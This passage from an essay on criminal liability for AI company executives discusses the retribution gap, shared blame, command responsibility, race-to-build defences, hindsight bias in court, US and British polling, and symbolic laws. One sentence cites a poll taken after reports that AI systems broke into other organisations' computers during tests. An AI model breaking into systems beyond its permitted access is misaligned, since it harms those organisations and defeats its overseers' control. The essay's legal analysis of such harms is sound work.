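A strict retributivist could reply that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this theoretical point but worries about what frustrated people will do. Prosecutors might stretch the definition of gross negligence to cover careful executives. If they refuse, people may lose respect for the law and take revenge themselves. After Uber's fatal self-driving crash in Tempe, people in a nearby city threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

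Danaher also sees an opportunity for opponents of retribution. If familiar punishments no longer fit the harm, the public might be more open to responses aimed at preventing future accidents.

Some people would punish the machine instead. Abbott and Sarch imagine two expert programmers whose separate contributions to a self-driving car interact in a way neither could have foreseen, making the car deliberately hit people in striped shirts. Neither programmer is guilty, but destroying the car's software might give victims some satisfaction and cost its owners money. Abbott and Sarch conclude that modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with more civil liability, would achieve much the same with less disruption. Danaher's more cynical objection is that manufacturers could make robots seem human so that the public blames the robot and not the company.

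The gap exists for the careful executive but not for the reckless one, who had read an accurate warning about this danger. Danaher is right that it would be unfair to call every maker of an unpredictable machine reckless, since society does not treat the makers of other useful devices that way. But people inside a company can know a particular danger well even when its AI system is unpredictable in general. Abbott and Sarch think almost all crimes involving AI can be traced to a person, though they mainly have in mind people who use AI as a tool.

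### Decisions that many people share

Large teams build advanced models, and Danaher argues that blame may be spread so thinly among their members that no individual deserves a punishment matching the harm. A chief executive might say that the board approved the release, the lawyers reviewed it and 40 managers signed forms.

Sharing a decision does not always divide the guilt. If two people rob a bank together, each is guilty of the whole robbery. If five directors read the nerve agent warning and vote to ignore it, each has knowingly endangered strangers. The chief executive who overruled the safety team has an even weaker excuse, because the record shows who made the decision.

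The excuse is much better when nobody knew all the relevant facts. Suppose one engineer knows that a filter sometimes fails, another knows that the model is good at chemistry, and a manager knows that testing finished a week early. Each makes a small mistake, and together the mistakes cause a disaster. Abbott and Sarch think it can be bad policy to trace such harm back to individuals whose carelessness was too slight to be a crime. The company may still deserve punishment for giving nobody the job of connecting the three facts, and so may an executive who deliberately arranged it that way.

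One proposed solution is to borrow command responsibility from military law and make senior managers answer for what their AI systems do. This can itself produce scapegoats. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about them. Danaher reports that many people consider the verdict unjust and that later versions of the doctrine have been more lenient. He also points out that the doctrine works poorly when a loose network of contributors, with no clear hierarchy, builds a system.

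Scapegoats are at least as likely to be junior employees as senior ones. In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged only the backup driver. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also faulted Uber's supervision of its drivers. She was not innocent, but a retributivist should be uneasy when only the person closest to the accident is prosecuted.

### Believing that building first is safer

Some AI executives sincerely believe that their company must build the most powerful systems before a careless rival does. This could be a good defence, because recklessness means taking an *unjustified* risk. In the invented example of the foreign rival, waiting increases the total risk of disaster if there is more than a one-in-three chance that it leads the rival to launch. An executive who launches early in that situation makes the world slightly safer and does not deserve punishment.

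But the belief deserves suspicion when the executive who holds it has a $10 million bonus at stake. If the heads of three competing companies each think that their own is the safest, at least two of them are wrong. A court should therefore ask whether the executive had evidence about the rival, considered it before the launch, and showed it to people who disagreed. An executive who honestly held the belief for poor reasons is still blameworthy, though less so than one who acted purely out of greed.

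Sincerity is a much weaker excuse for deceiving a regulator. An executive who thinks speed will save lives can give officials the evidence and ask permission to launch. Lying instead takes the decision away from the public, whose lives are at risk.

### Executives and ordinary defendants

Supporters of prison often appeal to equality. Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed her neighbour, eventually received a sentence of 15 years to life because she had known she was endangering lives. It would be hard to justify letting an executive who knowingly endangered thousands pay a fine from company funds instead. South Korean judges have suspended prison sentences under the workplace deaths law far more often than in ordinary criminal cases, which suggests that executives can receive gentler treatment even when the law allows prison.

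The comparison with Knoller is limited because her dogs offered no benefit to the neighbours, while a model released with a small risk may help millions of people. Harsh treatment of ordinary defendants can also be a reason to treat them more gently. Someone who thinks American sentences are already too long should not want to extend them to a new group merely for symmetry. Equality is a good argument for applying the same tests of guilt to executives and ordinary defendants, including proof of what the executive knew.

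### Gambles that ended badly

The reckless executive's decision to release the model would have been just as wrong if poisoners had never used it, so retributivists who judge people by their choices should want the same punishment either way. The philosopher David Lewis partially defended punishing bad outcomes more severely by comparing the practice to a lottery in which everyone who takes the same wrongful risk faces the same chance of a heavy sentence. On this view, the unlucky executive cannot complain of unequal treatment, because the lucky one faced the same chance. Lewis was not sure that this made the practice just.

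Hindsight is a more practical problem. Suppose a company's safety staff write 200 memos raising concerns about a model, and the chief executive rejects 150 of them for good reasons. If one of those 150 later proves correct, the jury will read it and may never see the other 149, so the executive will look as if they ignored a clear warning. Courts can reduce this unfairness by requiring prosecutors to show how strong the warning was at the time, and by letting the defence present the other warnings. A note that the model "felt risky" would fail such a test, but the nerve agent memo would pass because it reported what the model had already done.

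### What the public wants

In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute asked 1,004 likely US voters from online panels whether there should be "criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited child-targeted AI systems" or for systems "causing catastrophic harm". The institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports that 61% strongly agreed, 16% somewhat agreed, 12% were unsure, 4% somewhat disagreed and 8% strongly disagreed. Its *New Poll* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points.

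Criminal penalties also had fairly strong support relative to other ideas. When respondents had to choose between two principles at a time, they chose criminal penalties 60% of the time, compared with 43% for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe.

The Future of Life Institute has an interest in the result, since its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for criminal penalties for executives. The question also combines two very different wrongs, so some respondents may have been thinking only of children. It describes the executives as "responsible" without specifying whether they knew of the danger, and it does not mention prison. A respondent who agreed might want to jail the reckless executive, both executives, or neither.

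It is less clear that the British public blames individuals. When YouGov asked who was most responsible after reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, 56% chose the company that built and deployed the system and 14% chose individual researchers or engineers. Executives were not among the answers YouGov reported, so some people may have chosen the company because they blamed its leaders. When asked about prevention, 64% supported making companies legally liable for damage, which could mean lawsuits rather than prosecutions.

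These polls suggest that a narrow offence for executives would be popular and that prosecuting engineers would be much less popular, but they cannot show that punishment is deserved. If Danaher is right about the public's desire for someone to blame, high support for punishment is also a reason to protect careful executives from it.

### Condemnation that nobody enforces

A law can influence what people think is right even if it rarely leads to punishment. Some Swiss cantons used to impose a small, symbolic fine on people who did not vote, and the economist Patricia Funk found that turnout fell when cantons abolished it. Smith, Simpson and Huang's survey of American managers also suggested that the threat of punishment works partly by affecting how wrong an act seems. Slabe relies on a similar effect for his company offence but offers no evidence for it.

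According to Kahan, a law that condemns conduct much more harshly than police, prosecutors and jurors do can backfire, because they will avoid enforcing it and everyone else will then conclude that the conduct is not so bad. South Korea's suspended sentences may have had this effect, since other executives can infer from each one that a worker's death warrants a conviction but not prison.

Whether rare enforcement weakens a norm depends on why it is rare. If hardly anyone is convicted of lying to an AI regulator because hardly anyone lies, the norm is strong. But if newspapers publish the nerve agent memo and prosecutors do nothing, safety teams at other companies will conclude that their own warnings don't matter much either. A legislature that wants to condemn reckless releases would therefore do better to set a sentence of a year or two that judges are willing to impose than a 20-year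 maximum that they aren't willing to use.
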